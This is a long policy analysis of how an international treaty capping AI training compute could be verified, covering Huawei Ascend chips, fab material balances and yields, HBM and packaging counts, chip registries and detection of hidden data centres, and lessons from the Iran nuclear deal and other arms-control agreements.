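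In a later, more confident assessment, Koopmanschap and Barten expect that resident inspectors, cameras, power and network measurements, on-chip mechanisms and rerunning computations will together be sufficient. They base this on the literature and on the fallback of shutting a facility down, not on a trial of the whole system. They leave open whether external devices can verify every chip that lacks built-in security, which matters for the millions of accelerators already installed.

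That fallback resembles Article VII of the MIRI draft, under which owners must switch off chips that inspectors cannot verify. It would protect the cap, but a government that depended on the chips for public services would resist frequent shutdowns. Inspectors would then face pressure to accept weaker evidence.

### Reinforcement learning and larger clusters

All these methods are easier to apply if training and inference look different, and two trends are making them look more alike.

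Reinforcement learning is hard to tell apart from inference. In the run described in the *Beam Model Technical Report*, most of the chips were generating the model's attempts at tasks, which is inference, so an inspector could learn little from their power draw and memory use. Yet under the MIRI draft's broad definition of training, the whole operation would count towards the cap. Inspectors would need to know where the generated text went, since the same answer could go to a customer or back into training.

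Bandwidth limits work better against reinforcement learning than power measurements do. The chips that generate outputs need fresh copies of the model as it improves, and each copy is as large as a gradient. At 1.5 megabytes a second, a model with a trillion parameters would again take 15 days to reach a pod. A strict limit would slow reinforcement learning spread over many pods, but not a smaller run that fits inside one.

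The other trend is towards larger clusters for inference. Huawei joins hundreds or thousands of chips into a "SuperPoD" that works like a single computer, largely because each of its chips is weak. By September 2026 it had deployed more than 1,000 SuperPoDs based on the Ascend 910C, according to a report from its annual conference (李 2026, *刚刚，华为昇腾960超节点提前登场！*). Each holds up to 384 chips. The coming Atlas 960E will hold up to 4,096, and Huawei is marketing it for both training and inference on models of 10 trillion parameters, according to a copy of the press release (newswit 2026, *Huawei Launches the World's First NPO-based SuperPoD*).

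An Atlas 960E is 32 times as large as Scher and Thiergart's example of a pod and performs 8 × 10¹⁸ operations a second at 8-bit precision. At 40 percent utilisation, it would pass the MIRI draft's limit in under four days and reach 10²⁶ FLOP in about a year, without any outside connection. If inspectors accepted it as an inference pod, the bandwidth limit would still obstruct very large training runs but would not help enforce a low cap.

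An agreement could require smaller pods. A pod of 128 Ascend 950DTs, the higher-memory version of the current chip, has about 18 terabytes of memory. A model of 10 trillion parameters would fit, since it takes up 10 terabytes at 8-bit precision, though there would be less room for users' long conversations. A larger pod probably serves more users at lower cost, but it isn't strictly necessary. Beijing could fairly object to a limit that counted chips, since 128 Ascend 950s have only about half the computing power of 128 H100s. A limit in H100-equivalents would answer that objection.

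### Huawei's two versions of the Ascend 960

If inspectors cannot easily tell what chips are doing, a treaty might instead allow only chips that are bad at training. Huawei's next accelerator seems to offer a natural dividing line, because it comes in two versions and Peddie calls one of them, the Ascend 960DT, the training version. The other, the Ascend 960PR, follows two quarters later.

That label is only half right, because "DT" stands for decode and training, according to ServerNews' *ИИ-ускорители Huawei Ascend 960DT с 288 Гбайт памяти* (2026). Huawei explained the split when it announced the earlier Ascend 950 in the same two versions, PR and DT. In that keynote, *Groundbreaking SuperPoD Interconnect* (2025), Xu assigned the PR to prefill and recommendation systems, which need a lot of arithmetic but can manage with slower memory. He assigned the DT to decode and training because both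 need fast memory and fast links between chips.

A ban on Huawei's 950DT would take away the chip the company designed for generating answers. The 950DT's memory moves 4 terabytes a second, compared with 1.6 for the 950PR. When memory speed is the limit, a 950PR would generate text at about 40 percent of the 950DT's speed. A service that had only 950PRs would need more chips to do the same work, so the ban would give China a reason to build a larger fleet.

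The PR could also be used for training, since the two versions of the 950 share a processor die. *ascend 910*, a researcher's notes on the Ascend series, lists the faster PR at 486 trillion 16-bit operations a second, nearly nine-tenths as many as the best DT and about half as many as an H100. On paper, the 950PR's memory is also about half as fast as the H100's, which moves 3.35 terabytes a second. The balance between arithmetic and memory would therefore be familiar to a developer who could train on H100s, although Huawei's software is less mature and actual performance would probably be lower than these figures suggest.

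The 960 pair may differ more than the 950 pair. Shilov (2026), in *Huawei details AI accelerator roadmap, pulls in next-generation Ascend NPUs*, reports that the 960PR's 4-bit performance is twice what observers expected. Very low precision helps inference more than training, so a chip that gained speed only at that precision would be somewhat more specialised for inference. But Huawei designed the 960PR to work in groups of 4,096 and in clusters of more than a million, so it has the kind of links that large training runs need.

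A treaty could restrict those links. Huawei already sells the 950PR on a plug-in card, the Atlas 350, whose direct connections join only two or four cards. An agreement could permit inference chips only in that form. The cards could still communicate through the servers that hold them, so the restriction would slow training but not prevent it. A state that left the agreement could also mount its next batch of dies on different boards.

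Physically preventing training would require building the limit into the processor. Scher and Thiergart mention chips that perform operations in an inflexible order, which suits a particular kind of inference and might make training too inefficient to be practical. They warn that existing inference chips often don't prevent training, citing an engineer who described training a model on Amazon's Inferentia. They estimate that truly restricted chips would take one to four years, and China would then have to replace its general-purpose fleet with them. Its companies would also be unable to run new kinds of model that the design did not anticipate.

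If all that happened, the breakout reserve would shrink, because the state could not use the chips for training after it left the treaty. But its plants could go back to making ordinary accelerators. With no usable fleet and plants able to make 750,000 H100-equivalents a year, the state in the earlier calculation would complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in 168 days. With an unrestricted fleet of a million, it would need 89 days, so restricting the chips would delay the run by about 80 days. A treaty would have to limit the plants to delay it further.

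### What sets the conversion delay

A government that withdraws openly no longer needs to hide what its chips are doing, but it must get machines that served customers separately to train one model together. The worked example assumed this takes 60 days, though the real delay would depend on how the fleet was built.

Networking the chips is likely to take longest if the treaty has kept them in small, isolated pods. Huawei's Atlas 960E, for example, joins 4,096 chips using 5,500 new optical units in place of 48,000 conventional ones. At the conventional ratio, a million chips would need about 12 million conventional units. An ordinary training network would use fewer, but the state would still have to make or stockpile a great many parts, install them, and get them working.

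Huawei's schedule suggests that systems take longer to get ready than chips. According to *华为全联接大会* (董, 2026), the 960DT should be ready in the first quarter of 2027, but the SuperPoDs built around the 960 are due in the third and fourth quarters. That gap of two or three quarters includes time spent developing a new product, so copying a finished design should be quicker.

A government in a hurry could also train on poorly networked chips. Huawei says its interconnect raises the utilisation of a 100,000-chip cluster from 20 percent to 35 percent. In another speech at the same conference, the company claimed a 2.75-fold improvement over clusters of eight-chip servers, but that figure came from a simulation. With a million H100-equivalents, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP would take 58 days at 20 percent utilisation and 33 days at 35 percent. For that run, better networking would be worth waiting for only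 if it took less than 25 days to install. For a run of 10²⁸ FLOP, it would save about 248 days, and the state would have good reason to rebuild its network first.

These figures apply to chips that already have ordinary data-centre networking. Pods with connections of only a few megabytes a second would need at least that level of networking before they could begin training. Bandwidth limits are therefore more useful in a breakout than the other methods, because the state would still have physical work to do after the inspectors left. Requirements to submit records or allow power measurements would end when the government stopped complying.

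Software could cause the longest delay if the networking is already in place. DeepSeek's failed attempt to train a model on Ascend chips shows that connecting enough hardware does not guarantee a finished run. Epoch AI still considers Huawei's software far less mature than Nvidia's. But a state could keep improving it during the treaty through smaller permitted runs, and supporting training on its chips is part of Huawei's commercial strategy. Engineers could not, however, practise keeping a very large run going for weeks, and a few failed starts could take as long as the wiring.

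Chips in different cities are harder to combine than chips in one building because the links between cities are slower and scarcer. A fleet scattered among hundreds of companies would be awkward to combine, and moving the chips would take trucks, floor space and new cooling. The MIRI draft would bring chips into a small number of declared sites so that inspectors could watch them, but this would also shorten the delay by putting the chips where a departing government could most easily connect them. Keeping the pods isolated within those sites would remove part of that advantage.

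Power should be a smaller obstacle if the chips stay where they are, since an inference centre already has the electricity and cooling to run them. A site planned around decode might have somewhat too little of both, because the steady, heavy arithmetic of training draws more power. The operator could then run the chips more slowly or leave some off. Getting more electricity would become a serious constraint mainly if the state moved its fleet to one place or added large numbers of chips.

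For a fleet in isolated pods, networking would probably determine the delay, and months are more plausible than weeks. For a fleet already in SuperPoDs at a few large sites, which is the kind Huawei is selling its customers, the delay might be mostly software testing, and 60 days could be an overestimate.

Inspectors can keep a government from starting the conversion before it withdraws. On site, they would see deliveries of optical equipment, new cables between pods or trial runs across several pods, and other governments would have warning of a breakout while they could still respond through diplomacy. In the worked example, a state with a million chips needed 89 days to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP, and one with 3 million needed 70. Conversion accounted for 60 days in both cases, and good verification can protect that delay. It cannot affect the time for the run itself, 29 days or 10, which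 depends on how many chips the state owns when it sends the inspectors home.

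## Technical studies: counting chips at the fab and in the fleet

Inspectors can count a state's chips at the plants that make them or at the sites that hold them. Counting at the plants shows how fast the fleet can grow, and it catches new chips before anyone can hide them. But it misses chips made before the treaty began, so to verify a ceiling on the whole fleet, inspectors also need to search data centres, warehouses and scrapyards.

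### What inspectors would need to see

In a fab-level declaration, a plant's operator lists its machines and reports its wafer starts and yield. Inspectors check the list against the machines on the floor and the reported figures against the production logs. The logs show what the plant makes now, but its machines determine how much it could make if the state withdrew from the agreement, which may be much more. CSIS's *DeepSeek, Huawei, Export Controls, and the Future of the U.S.-China AI Race*, in a passage reproduced on the industry forum SemiWiki, cites industry sources who said in December 2024 that SMIC had enough lithography machines for 85,000 wafers a month on its 14-nanometre and finer lines. A year later, SemiAnalysis conservatively estimated SMIC's capacity at 7 nanometres and below at 45,000 wafers a month. An equipment list would help inspectors judge how many of the other machines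 could switch to the finer chips.

A production quota also requires a count of finished accelerators, which inspectors could take at final test, the last step before a chip leaves the packaging plant. They would also need a rule for weighting chips by computing power, so that a fast chip uses more of the quota than a slow one.

A fleet ceiling requires the most verification. The state must declare every accelerator it holds on the first day, and a registry must record each chip's moves between sites. When the state reports a chip as retired, inspectors need proof that it no longer works.

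Barnett and colleagues rate fab inspections as "medium" in technological readiness, meaning significant effort is needed before anyone can use them. They give a "high" rating to tracking chip shipments, to periodic inspections of data centres, and to confirming that a fab has shut down. Satellite images and electricity use can show that a plant has stopped, but not whether it made 50,000 accelerators last year or 75,000. A total ban on production would therefore be easier to verify than a quota.

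### A material balance for one fab

A material balance compares what enters a plant with what leaves it. Inspectors should be able to account for every die on every wafer as a finished product, as scrap, or as stock still in the building. For a fab that supplies accelerators, the calculation is

*Accelerators per year = wafers per month × 12 × dies per wafer × yield / dies per accelerator*

Suppose a fab starts 5,000 wafers a month, each with room for 80 large dies, and 40 percent of the dies work. It makes 4.8 million dies a year, of which 1.92 million work. At two dies per accelerator, that is enough for 960,000 accelerators.

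If the true yield is 50 percent and the operator reports 40 percent, the good dies are enough for 1.2 million accelerators, and 240,000 of them go unreported even though the operator has declared every wafer. Over four years the unreported accelerators would total 960,000, nearly doubling the fleet of a state limited to one million. The operator may not have lied at first, because yields rise as engineers gain experience, and a figure that was right in January can be far too low by December.

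The invented inputs turn out to be close to real estimates. Zafar, in *Morgan Stanley Guts SMIC’s Huawei AI GPU Revenue By More Than 50%*, reported the bank's figures for SMIC in 2025: 7,000 AI wafers a month, 78 Ascend 910B dies on each, and a yield of 30 percent. An Ascend 910C contains two of these dies, so the wafers would supply about 983,000 910Cs a year. The bank expected the yield to reach 70 percent by 2027. At that yield the same wafers would supply 2.3 million, and an operator who still declared 30 percent would hide 1.3 million. (The figures come from part of a report that somebody posted on social media, so they are only a rough guide.)

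Morgan Stanley also expected SMIC to make at most 18,000 AI wafers a month by 2027. At that volume, a difference of one percentage point in yield would change output by 84,000 accelerators a year.

Outsiders' estimates of Huawei's yields differ by much more than a percentage point. According to DIGITIMES, press reports in September 2024 put yields at 20 percent for the 910C and 50 percent for the 910B, and Huawei later doubled the 910C figure. At 7,000 wafers a month, yields of 20 to 50 percent would produce between 655,000 and 1.6 million accelerators a year.

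Part of the disagreement may be about what "yield" means. If half of all dies worked and a packaging plant joined them in pairs without testing them, only a quarter of the pairs would contain two good dies. CSIS's sources thought that about 75 percent of 910Cs survived packaging, which would lower the total to 19 percent, close to the reported 20. That may be a coincidence, since manufacturers normally test dies before pairing them. Still, a treaty would have to define yield separately for each step, or an operator could choose the most convenient definition.

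An operator can also misreport packaging losses. If it reports that 75 percent of accelerators survive packaging, the dies for 960,000 should yield 720,000 finished ones. If 85 percent actually survive, the plant produces 816,000 and can hide the other 96,000.

The time it takes to make a chip adds to the uncertainty in the balance. Tom's Hardware cites a JP Morgan estimate that SMIC needs about eight months to turn a new wafer into a packaged Ascend. At that pace, the fab in the example would have 40,000 wafers in process at any time, enough for 640,000 accelerators before packaging losses. Inspectors would have to count these unfinished wafers at the start and end of every year. A government that left the treaty would keep them and could finish them even if it started no new ones.

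### Counting scrap, memory and packages

Inspectors can check a declared yield at later stages of production. When a wafer is finished, a machine touches electrical probes to each die and records whether it works. The working dies go to packaging and the rest become scrap, which inspectors can also count.

In the example, an operator who declares a 40 percent yield should have 2.88 million failed dies at the end of the year. If the true yield is 50 percent, there are only 2.4 million, and the operator has to explain where the other 480,000 went. The operator could fill the gap by putting good dies in the reject bins and collecting them after leaving the treaty. One in six dies in the bins would then work, so inspectors who retested 20 at random would have a 97 percent chance of finding at least one working die.

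Chipmakers often sell dies with a few faulty parts as slower models, so the line between good and failed dies isn't sharp. Inspectors would need to count those models as accelerators too. The plant would also have to keep its scrap until inspectors could watch it being destroyed.

Counting HBM stacks provides a check that doesn't depend on the logic fab. Each 910C needs eight stacks, so the declared 960,000 accelerators would use 7.68 million, and the hidden 240,000 would need another 1.92 million. If inspectors can count stacks to within 5 percent, they could miss at most 384,000, enough for 48,000 accelerators. This reduces the possible error by four-fifths without relying on the fab's yield figures.

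Inspectors can also check test records. Every accelerator needs time on a test machine before it ships, so inspectors would have reason to look further if the machines ran for much longer than the declared output requires.

Analysts already make a rougher version of these checks from outside. Epoch AI uses estimates of chip volumes to work out the logic wafers, packaging wafers and HBM the chips must have used. It estimates the supply of advanced logic by dividing TSMC's published revenue from each process by the price of a wafer. Inspectors could use the plants' own records instead of revenue figures, and would need to, because a company hiding production could also hide the revenue.

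The balance also fails if parts come from elsewhere. Huawei built many of its Ascends from dies made by TSMC, which a count at SMIC would have missed. Government sources told CSIS there were more than 2 million of these dies, while SemiAnalysis counted over 2.9 million. The difference between the two figures is enough for about 450,000 accelerators. Memory can also arrive unnoticed. SemiAnalysis reports that some HBM reached China inside non-functional chips whose only valuable part was the memory. An opening inventory would therefore have to include loose dies, loose memory, and scrap chips that still carry usable HBM.

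### Logic, memory or packaging

A quota could apply to logic wafers, HBM stacks or finished packages. Logic wafers are the hardest of these to police because phone chips are made on the same lines. SMIC's advanced capacity in 2026 is about 60,000 wafers a month. If 5,000 of those were declared as AI wafers, and one in 20 of the other 55,000 were AI wafers that inspectors mistook for phone wafers, the state would gain an extra 528,000 accelerators a year, at the example's yield of 16 per wafer.

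Scher and colleagues think AI chips are easy to tell from phone chips because they have a lot of HBM and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices. But the packaging plant adds the HBM after the fab has made the wafer, so inspectors at the fab would have to identify chips by the size and layout of their dies. For now that should work fairly well, since each die in an Ascend 950 is about three times as large as a recent Huawei phone processor. A state that wanted to confuse inspectors could design an accelerator out of many phone-sized dies, though joining them would reduce performance somewhat.

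An HBM quota would do little harm to makers of phones and laptops and would mainly restrict the chips best suited to training. But half of the Ascends that Epoch AI expects Huawei to make in 2026 are 950PRs, which probably have no HBM. The quota would miss these chips, which make up more than two-fifths of the computing power of that year's Ascends. It would also give Huawei a reason to design more accelerators around ordinary memory, which is too widespread for inspectors to count.

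An HBM quota would also have a yield problem if inspectors counted memory wafers. CXMT's yield, which Popa reported as 20 to 30 percent, could rise a lot, and each wafer would then produce more usable HBM. CXMT also makes other products on the same lines, and by Epoch AI's figures only about 9 percent of its memory wafers go to HBM in 2026. If the company secretly moved a tenth of the other wafers to HBM, and had the equipment to stack the extra dies, it would double its HBM output.

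Counting finished stacks would avoid both problems, but inspectors would have to follow the memory from one company to another. SemiAnalysis notes that foreign HBM makers do the stacking themselves, while in China, packaging firms such as JCET and Tongfu are building capacity to stack CXMT's dies.

Packaging looks like the best place to count chips. Both versions of the Ascend 950 have two logic dies that a plant must join, so a count of packages includes chips without HBM. Inspectors also don't need to know the logic fab's yield, because they count finished chips.

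One weakness of a packaging quota is that a state could hide a packaging line. Epoch AI finds that China can still import many of the tools for bonding dies together, and Chinese companies have begun to make their own. Huawei has also started to stack logic layers in its phone processors, which it makes in the tens of millions, so advanced bonding equipment will no longer be a sign that a plant makes accelerators.

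The other weakness is that a state could stockpile unpackaged dies. Suppose a treaty allowed 250,000 packages a year while the fab in the example kept running. Each year the state could set aside good dies for another 710,000 accelerators, and after four years it would have enough for 2.8 million. It could package them after leaving the treaty, as fast as its packaging lines and memory supply allowed. Huawei did something similar with dies from TSMC, using them for much of its production in 2024 and 2025. A quota on packages would also need a limit on stocks of dies and HBM.

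### Changing designs

A quota that counted chips without weighting them by performance would soon become ineffective. If Huawei doubled performance with each generation as planned, the same number of chips would have four times the computing power by late 2028.

Counting in H100-equivalents would solve that problem, but governments would first have to agree on what to measure. Epoch AI compares chips by their speed at 8-bit precision, except for the 910C, which it compares at 16 bits because that chip doesn't support 8-bit arithmetic. If Huawei used only Chinese HBM, its output in 2028 would equal about 1 million H100s in arithmetic but 2.8 million in memory bandwidth. Arithmetic matters more for a large training run, while bandwidth matters more for generating text, and so for the number of AI researchers that a fleet could run. Beijing would have good reason to prefer counting by arithmetic,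 since that would make its chips look weaker.

In their draft, Scher and colleagues measure the total computing power of a cluster instead of defining an AI chip, because they see no clear line between AI chips and other advanced chips. That works in a data centre, but chips at a plant are not yet in a cluster, and inspectors must decide which production lines to watch. The draft leaves the definition of an AI chip for this purpose to an annex.

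Updating the annex could be slow. In an emergency, the treaty's technical body can make immediate 30-day changes to the training threshold, the size of a monitored cluster or the limits on research. The draft doesn't allow this for the definitions of AI chips and chip plants, and either Washington or Beijing could veto changes to them. Huawei's roadmap has a new generation of Ascend chips every year until 2030, so a list of chip models would need revising at least once a year.

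### Yields as secrets

Yields are trade secrets because a competitor could work out a company's costs from them. In China's case they are also close to military secrets. The United States restricts chipmaking equipment to slow Chinese production, and it could learn from accurate yields which restrictions hurt most. Disclosing a full list of machines could harm Beijing more. SemiAnalysis describes a growing network of shell companies around Huawei's fabs and large stockpiles of foreign equipment. A declaration would reveal which machines had reached which plants, and Washington could use it to close the remaining supply routes.

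A state cannot keep its yields secret by declaring only wafers and dies. Any complete material balance shows an inspector how many dies went in and how many good ones came out, and the yield is the second number divided by the first.

Counting only finished packages would expose less, but inspectors could not tell if dies disappeared before reaching the packaging plant. A compromise might be to seal the fab's records and open them only if the counts of packages, scrap and memory did not match. China would still have to trust inspectors not to invent a mismatch to get at the records, and other states would have to trust that the sealed records were genuine.

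### Finding the chips that already exist

Koopmanschap and Barten conclude that new chips are much easier to control than hidden old ones. If every new accelerator went straight into a monitored facility, inspectors would need to search for hidden chips only once, when the treaty began, though that search may be too difficult for them.

The search can start from sales records. Koopmanschap and Barten cite Epoch AI's count of 20.2 million AI chips worldwide, of which it traced 15.7 million to an owner. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming the owners, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that more work could trace most of these chips to an owner, leaving on the order of a million unaccounted for. The search must also establish where the chips are. Epoch AI has located facilities that hold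 about 15 percent of the total, though it looked only for large ones.

Satellites can find big data centres without permission. Koopmanschap and Barten put the lower limit for detection at about 10 megawatts, the power that 10,000 H100s need. A site of that size has tall cooling towers or large water chillers, which are unusual for a building of about 2,000 square metres. A site with 1,000 H100s can use the same air-cooled chillers as a hospital or a supermarket, and 100 H100s fit in a 12-metre shipping container.

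The 10-megawatt limit comes mainly from one test, in which an automatic classifier found every data centre above that size and missed all four below it. Koopmanschap and Barten acknowledge that a single study cannot settle what intelligence agencies might find, and the study does not cover deliberate concealment. They think a state would struggle to hide 100,000 H100-equivalents, but they can't rule out hidden sites with 10,000 to 100,000. At 40 percent utilisation, a training run of 10²⁶ FLOP would take about 290 days at a site with 10,000 and about 29 days at one with 100,000.

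Many small sites would be harder to find than one large one. A state could divide 240,000 H100-equivalents among about 24 buildings, each just below the limit for satellite detection. Aircraft could take closer pictures, and electricity records could reveal sites with a heavy, constant load, but inside China both methods would require Beijing's cooperation. A search of electricity records would also turn up many factories, hospitals and cryptocurrency mines.

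China's smuggled chips are the largest gap in any baseline. ChinaTalk's low and high estimates differ by more than a million H100-equivalents, about as many as China's plants will make in 2026. Beijing may not have a full list either, since the buyers had strong reasons to keep quiet. To declare these chips, the Chinese government would have to admit they were in the country and persuade their owners to come forward. A promise from Washington not to prosecute or punish the buyers would probably help more than additional satellite surveillance.

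Scher and colleagues consider doing their 120-day inventory in stages, with sites above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. That would help inspectors, who can't visit every site at once, but it would give owners of small clusters longer to move them. Groups of up to 16 H100-equivalents could stay outside the registry. A state would need nearly 2,700 such groups to hold 43,000 H100-equivalents, enough to complete a run of 10²⁷ FLOP in two years. The draft forbids splitting clusters to avoid the rules, but inspectors would have trouble proving that someone had done so.

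### Keeping the registry honest

Once the baseline exists, inspectors have to keep checking it. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) sets out how the US Commerce Department could do this for chips that American companies sell abroad. Inspectors would visit a data centre, with or without warning, compare the number of chips and their serial numbers with the exporter's report, and record any discrepancies in a central database. The paper warns that owners can fake such inspections, citing as an example the 2026 indictment of three men linked to Super Micro, an American server maker, for allegedly conspiring to smuggle chips to China.

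A chip registry is harder to verify when a state makes its own chips. When chips are exported, the seller's and buyer's records come from different countries, and inspectors can compare them. Huawei and its Chinese customers answer to the same government, which could have Huawei give two chips the same serial number or leave some chips without one. To prevent this, inspectors would need to be present at final test and record each chip before it left the plant.

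Chips could also identify themselves electronically, using a secret key inside each one. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* discusses using such keys to report a chip's location, and warns that anyone who extracted the key could fake the report. The chip's designer would be especially well placed to do that.

Old chips need as much attention as new ones. The draft by Scher and colleagues requires supervised destruction and bans salvaging parts without permission. The salvage ban matters because high-bandwidth memory (HBM) is the scarcest part of a Chinese accelerator. A state that scrapped 100,000 old 910Cs and kept their HBM would have 800,000 stacks for new chips.

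### The Chinese supply chain

Koopmanschap and Barten are confident about new chips because few companies make them, and they expect production to stay concentrated in the coming years. But China has been building a separate supply chain, which Scher and colleagues mention as an exception to their claim that production is easy to monitor.

China's AI chip supply chain is still fairly concentrated. SMIC makes most of the advanced logic chips, at two main sites. TrendForce reports that Hua Hong, which used to specialise in older processes, now makes them too, and Huawei has plants of its own, some with unclear ownership. In memory, CXMT has three fabs that use 12-inch wafers (Zhang, 2026, *Several Chinese chipmakers post upbeat Q3 earnings*), and the smaller XMC also makes HBM. Including the packaging firms, inspectors would have at least a dozen plants to cover, which is manageable if Beijing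 lets them in.

The number is likely to grow, however. CSIS reports that Huawei's founder, Ren Zhengfei, told Xi Jinping in February 2025 that he was leading a network of more than 2,000 companies, whose goal was for China to meet over 70 percent of its own needs across the semiconductor industry by 2028. Most of those companies presumably make materials, tools and parts that inspectors could ignore, but the plan is for Chinese production to spread, and local governments are encouraging this.

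Tracking EUV machines would also do little to help find Chinese plants, because SMIC doesn't use them. SemiAnalysis says that an older type of ASML machine, which China can still import, is good enough for 7-nanometre logic if cost doesn't matter. Inspectors would therefore have to consider ordinary fabs with these older machines as possible sources of AI chips.

A completely secret fab still seems unlikely. Koopmanschap and Barten think that a plant able to make frontier chips is too large and complex to build covertly today, and Huawei's experience supports them. Between 2022 and 2024, the company went from buying almost no chipmaking equipment to being the world's fourth-largest buyer. Outside analysts noticed, partly because foreign companies sold it the machines. But as Huawei's own toolmaker, SiCarrier, replaces those suppliers, analysts will lose the sales records as a source of evidence.

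Chip production is concentrated enough for inspectors to count chips if China lets them in, but not enough for other countries to stop production against China's will, since refusing to supply TSMC's customers wouldn't affect SMIC. Koopmanschap and Barten also don't settle how the United States and China would check each other's domestic enforcement, which accounts for most of the difficulty.

### Verification burdens compared

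The table compares the four options for a state like China. The errors for declarations and quotas come from the example fab, and the error for a ceiling comes from the estimates of smuggled chips.

| Option | Sites to inspect | Secrets exposed | Largest likely error | Breakout route left open |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training cap | All sizeable AI data centres | Code, models and users' data, depending on the method | Training disguised as inference: 1 percent of a million chips' yearly work is 1.3 × 10²⁶ FLOP | The whole fleet and all the plants |
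| Fab-level declarations | At least a dozen logic, memory and packaging plants | Yields, machines and suppliers | 240,000 accelerators a year if the yield is 50 percent instead of 40 | The same, but other states know roughly how large the reserve is |
| Production quota | The same plants, with a constant presence at packaging and final test | Total output and new designs, plus yields if inspectors check the whole balance | About 48,000 accelerators a year with a good HBM count; far more if a packaging line is hidden or the chips use other memory | The existing fleet, idle production lines, and any stocks of dies and memory |
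| Fleet ceiling | All sizeable data centres, warehouses and scrapping sites, plus the plants if the state makes its own chips | The location and owner of nearly every accelerator, including military and smuggled ones | More than 1 million H100-equivalents in the first inventory | The permitted fleet, and plants that can run at full speed after withdrawal |

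## Arms-control cases: limits on use, stocks and production

No government has yet accepted a quota or a ceiling on AI chips. But governments have negotiated over battleships, missiles and nuclear material, and each time they had to choose between limiting what a state does, what it owns and what it can make. Scher and colleagues discuss such precedents alongside their draft. Governments tried a different choice in each of the five cases below.

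| Agreement | What it limited | How others checked | Reserve left | How it ended |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Iran nuclear deal, 2015 | Enrichment level, centrifuges, uranium stock, new centrifuges | Resident inspectors, seals, inventories of parts | Surplus centrifuges in storage | The US left in 2018; Iran exceeded the limits from 2019 |
| Washington Naval Treaty, 1922 | Total tonnage and replacement of large warships | Notices between governments | Shipyards, cruisers, merchant ships | Japan gave notice in 1934; expired in 1936 |
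| SALT I, 1972 | Missile launchers | Satellites | Stored missiles, missile plants, extra warheads | Expired in 1977, then informally observed |
| INF Treaty, 1987 | All ground-launched missiles of 500–5,500 km range | Inspections, including at plant gates | Plants making similar missiles | The US left in 2019, citing a Russian violation |
| Fissile material cut-off | Production for weapons | Undecided | All existing stocks, unless included | Blocked before serious negotiation |

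### The Iran deal and its one-year target

Iran's enrichment plants posed much the same problem as AI chips, because the same machines can serve permitted and prohibited purposes. A gas centrifuge spins uranium to raise the share of uranium-235, the isotope that sustains a chain reaction. Power reactors typically need less than 5 percent and bombs about 90 percent. In the *Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action* (2015), Iran promised six world powers, including the United States and China, that it would enrich to no more than 3.67 percent for 15 years. The agreement combined this limit on use, which is comparable to a training cap, with other kinds of limits.

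They also limited Iran to 5,060 working centrifuges of its oldest type for ten years, and to 300 kilograms of low-enriched uranium for 15 years. Before the deal, Iran had nearly 20,000 centrifuges, according to the White House's *The Historic Deal that Will Prevent Iran from Acquiring a Nuclear Weapon*, and about 10,000 kilograms of uranium, according to an earlier White House summary. The goal was to lengthen breakout time (the time needed to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb) from two or three months to at least a year.

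Neither cap would have achieved this alone. By the standard formula for enrichment work, making 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium, about one bomb's worth, takes only a quarter as much work from 3.67 percent uranium as from natural uranium. The permitted 300 kilograms was too little for a bomb, so Iran would have had to start mostly from natural uranium. If the deal had capped the centrifuges but left Iran its old stock, the year would have shrunk to about four months. If it had capped the stock and left the centrifuges, breakout would have taken about three. (Both are rough figures, scaled from the official estimate of 12 months.)

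A third limit covered centrifuge production. The Bipartisan Policy Center's *Can Iran Gain Nuclear Weapons Capability While Complying with the Deal?* calculated that, with 300 kilograms of uranium, Iran would need about 13 times the permitted enrichment capability to break out within four weeks. Without monitoring of the factories, Iran could have stockpiled centrifuge parts and assembled them after leaving the deal.

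The deal therefore let Iran make centrifuges only for permitted needs. When a centrifuge failed, Iran had to replace it with one from its surplus, and only after inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) had confirmed the failure. It could make more of the old type only if the surplus fell to 500. Inspectors were to count and number every rotor tube and bellows, the parts that spin, and Iran had to declare the machines that shaped them. This surveillance was to last 20 years, twice as long as the cap on centrifuges. The equivalent for chips would be a quota on accelerators, backed by inventories of logic dies and memory and a register of the machines that make them.

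A training cap alone resembles the 3.67 percent enrichment limit alone. Suppose Iran had respected that limit but built 100,000 of its old centrifuges and accumulated a large stock of low-enriched uranium. By the same arithmetic, it could then have broken the limit and made enough weapons-grade uranium for a bomb in about a week.

The deal still left Iran a reserve, because it could put more than 13,000 surplus centrifuges into monitored storage instead of destroying them. The caps were also due to start expiring in January 2026, and breakout time would then have begun to fall even if everybody had complied, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Iran and Nuclear Weapons Production* (2026).

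### Breakout time after the American withdrawal

The United States announced in May 2018 that it was leaving the Iran nuclear deal. Iran began exceeding the deal's limits in July 2019, and in February 2021 it stopped the extra monitoring the deal required. Breakout time had fallen to three or four months by December 2020, according to the Arms Control Association (2021). An American official put it at as little as one week in March 2022, and the Defense Intelligence Agency put it at "probably less than one week" in May 2025.

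Much of the fall came from Iran having already enriched some of its uranium to 60 percent. Enriching uranium from 60 to 90 percent takes little more than a hundredth of the work of getting to 90 percent from natural uranium. A powerful permitted AI model could give a state the same kind of head start.

Iran also learned from running better centrifuges. American officials judged that returning to the old limits would have lengthened breakout time, but not to a full year, because Iran would have kept what it had learned. A state that spent years raising its chip yields or improving its training software would keep those gains too.

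Other governments could see much of this happening, which is some evidence against relying on declarations by chip plants without also setting a limit. The deal had an unusual way to punish violations. Under the UN Security Council's *Resolution 2231 (2015)*, any party could report a serious breach, and UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, so Iran's friends on the Council could not prevent this with a veto. Britain, France and Germany used the procedure in August 2025, more than three years after breakout time had fallen to about a week.

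Under the MIRI draft, either the United States or China can veto a production limit. A chip treaty could remove that veto by borrowing the reversed vote, so that the limit applied by default.

In June 2025, before the sanctions, Israel and the United States bombed Iran's enrichment plants, and the IAEA withdrew its inspectors. The attacks destroyed or badly damaged the known plants, but the agency lost track of what remained. Reuters' *IAEA increasingly concerned about Iranian enrichment plant, its report says* (2026) reports that Iran had declared another enrichment plant at Isfahan the day before the bombing began, and that in November 2026 the IAEA still did not know its exact location. The agency also could not establish the size or location of Iran's uranium stock, which included 440.9 kilograms enriched to 60 percent before the attacks, according to EconoTimes' *IAEA Chief Presses Iran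 for Access as Uranium Stockpile Remains Unverified* (2026).

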